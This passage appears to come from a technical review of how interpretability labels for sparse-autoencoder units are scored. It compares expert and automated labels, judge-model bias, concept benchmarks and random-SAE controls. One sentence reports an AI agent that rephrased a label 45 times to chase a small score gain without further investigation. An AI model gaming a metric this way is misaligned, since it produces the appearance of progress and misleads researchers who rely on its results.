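| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The post's summary compares 58 percent for the experts with 84 percent for Delphi, but the 58 is a detection score and the 84 is a mean of three scores. The gap is still large when the same measure is used for both, at 27 points on detection and 16 points on the mean.

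One explanation is that the experts wrote worse labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the expert labels were better, because they covered weak activations, edge cases and effects on the output. However, the experts had been asked to cover these things, and no independent readers rated the labels. It would help to know whether other people could predict activations better with the expert labels than with Delphi's.

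The authors see the results as weak evidence that the units limit the scores, since many SAE units have no clean one-sentence description. This fits their finding that the best available score averaged 92 percent for units whose activation was concentrated on one token and 77 percent for those with the most scattered activation. But differences between units can't explain the gap between the experts and Delphi, because both labelled the same 27 units.

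The remaining explanation is the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and at least one example strongly suggests it. For a unit that responds to "so far", Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert label included the same phrase, added "thus far" and "to date", and noted which word activates the unit, but it scored 59 percent. Every text that fits the short label also fits the long one, and random negatives seldom contain the two extra phrases, so a judge that applied both labels correctly would give them similar scores. Another expert label described a unit's effect on the next word, which detection does not test, and scored 55 percent. Delphi's label for that unit described the input and scored 85.5 percent.

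All this suggests that the score rewards labels that are short and easy to apply, and that the test causes some of the experts' disadvantage. With 27 units, it is hard to say how much. The agent's behaviour is another reason for caution, since it rephrased one unit's label 45 times in pursuit of a 2 percent gain without investigating the unit any further. Both the agent and Delphi scored lower than a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result.

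Very low scores are just as hard to interpret. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a blog post about 40 units in a Gemma 3 text model, reports detection scores close to chance for every labelling method tested. The labels were based on each unit's five strongest examples, and the test used the next ten. Paulo and colleagues obtained much higher scores with a similar test, so the low scores could be due to the small number of examples, the units or a fault in the set-up.

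### Concepts that people have annotated

Tests against human annotations don't require a judge. Klotz and colleagues start with a concept that people have marked in a set of images and look for units that match it. They count a unit as on if its activation is above zero, and compute the F1 between the unit and the concept. Because an SAE may split a concept such as "striped belly" between a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies, they also match small groups of units. They build each group one unit at a time, each time adding the unit that best covers the concept images the group has missed so far. A group counts as on if any of its units is on.

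Larger dictionaries match better by chance alone, since there are more units to choose from. Klotz and colleagues found that the F1 of an untrained SAE rises steadily with its size, so they subtract this baseline.

A unit can still match a concept by responding to other things that appear with it. For the concept "sports ball", the best unit's top four images were all tennis scenes, and one showed no ball. To detect such cases, the researchers used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that should differ in only one concept. One set has 2,933 pairs of bird pictures in which one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. The other has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one kind of object is removed.

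The score for these pairs, called TAPAScore, is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}.$$

The first term is the average change in the units matched to the added attribute, where switching on counts as 1, switching off as −1 and no change as 0. The second is the same average for the units matched to the removed attribute. Suppose that in 100 pairs the units for the added attribute switch on 40 times and off 5 times, and those for the removed attribute switch on 10 times and off 30 times. The score is then 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55.

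Testing on the edited pairs changed the assessment of some SAEs. As the TopK dictionaries for the bird images grew, their match with the annotations improved, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all SAEs, the two measures were positively correlated on birds, but on everyday scenes the correlation was near zero or negative, depending on how the researchers matched units to concepts. A good statistical match to a concept is weak evidence that the unit's activation will change with the concept.

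The benchmark also has errors. Some birds are annotated incorrectly, and a unit that responds to orange anywhere is penalized for orange plumage on the underside. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 10 percent of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted. The edits also switched units on or off for attributes that should not have changed, in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for everyday scenes.

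A larger limit is that people have annotated few of the things units respond to. Klotz and colleagues can test whether an SAE has units for 312 bird attributes or 80 kinds of object, but not whether a label is right for a unit that responds to anything else. For labelling systems, such data may be most useful for checking the test scores themselves. One could give each matched unit the name of its concept and several deliberately wrong names, and see which scores are highest for the correct name.

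### Labels for nearly random units

The random-direction controls of Ferrando and colleagues tested unrelated labels on real units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) worked with text models and instead made the units partly random, to see whether they would still get good labels.

They trained normal SAEs and three restricted versions on the same vectors from Gemma 2 2B:

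- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder keeps its random values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 units from each SAE and judged the labels in a balanced detection test. For one SAE design, average accuracy was 0.90 with normal training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, about 30 percent of units still scored above 0.7, and some had labels for abstract themes, such as words about kindness.

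The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it first looks. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that value. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of these vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 would reflect a great deal of learning. The encoder, which determines when a unit is on, also trained as usual. With the encoder frozen, which is the stricter control, most units did not get good labels.

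The label "words about kindness" may accurately describe when a partly random unit is on, because a model's vectors for similar texts lie close together and even a random direction can pick out a group of them. The high score then supports the label as a description, but not the further claim that the model itself uses kindness as a separate feature, which is often the reason people want the label.

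The detection test may also be too coarse to show the difference because its negatives are random. Trained units might score relatively higher if the test included near misses.

In vision, the evidence is mixed. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs on CLIP with random ones, but only by looking at activating images. Some trained units were clearer in two of the four layers, and many in the other two were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues made a similar comparison using numerical scores. On both of their image sets, the average monosemanticity score barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations. They acknowledge that the score was designed for single units, and an average can hide a minority of very clear ones. But the F1 score they used to measure the match to annotated concepts dropped clearly without training, and TAPAScore fell almost to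 zero.

No one seems to have run a complete labelling pipeline on an untrained SAE from a VLM and published the label scores. Doing so would take no more resources than labelling a trained SAE of the same size, and it would show how much of a typical score comes from the encoder's tendency to group similar images.

### One model as explainer and judge

In several of these studies, the same model writes the labels and judges them. Chiaburu and colleagues use one Gemma model for both tasks, Meissen and colleagues mostly use GPT-4.1, and Korznikov and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini. If the model makes the same mistake in both tasks, a wrong label can still get a perfect score.

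Suppose the same model labels a unit and tests the label, and it mistakes every cormorant for a loon, another diving bird. If the unit responds to cormorants, the model labels it "loon". In a balanced test with 100 cormorants and 100 other birds, none of them loons, the model then classifies every cormorant as a loon and none of the other birds as loons, for an accuracy of 1.00. A judge that can tell the two birds apart would classify none of the 200 images as loons, for an accuracy of 0.50. Someone who trusted the first score and searched the dictionary for loons would find the cormorant unit.

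This may have happened with the "red lipstick" attribute that GPT-4.1 labelled "Dark/Black Lipstick", if the model also classified red lips as dark when it evaluated the label.

When the same model writes and judges a label, shared errors can inflate the score only so far, because the activations come from the network under study. A label unrelated to the unit will still score near chance. But a misleading label can score well if the model consistently misnames something the unit does respond to, or uses a phrase in a sense that a reader would not recognise.

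Using a second model as the judge helps, but less if the two models learned from similar data or receive the same faulty input. In the caption-based test of Chiaburu and colleagues, any explainer and judge would receive the same LLaVA captions, including their errors. A similar overlap exists in tests that don't use a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues and Lanza and colleagues use CLIP to score labels for units in LLaVA, whose vision encoder also comes from CLIP. If CLIP confuses two things, both the unit and the test may fail to distinguish them.

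People can catch these errors if they apply the labels themselves. The closest evidence in vision comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o was more lenient than human experts. A stronger check would give people and the judge model the same labels and new images, including near misses, and compare their predictions for each unit. Testing a few dozen units would be enough to detect a large systematic difference, but not to verify each label in a dictionary of thousands.
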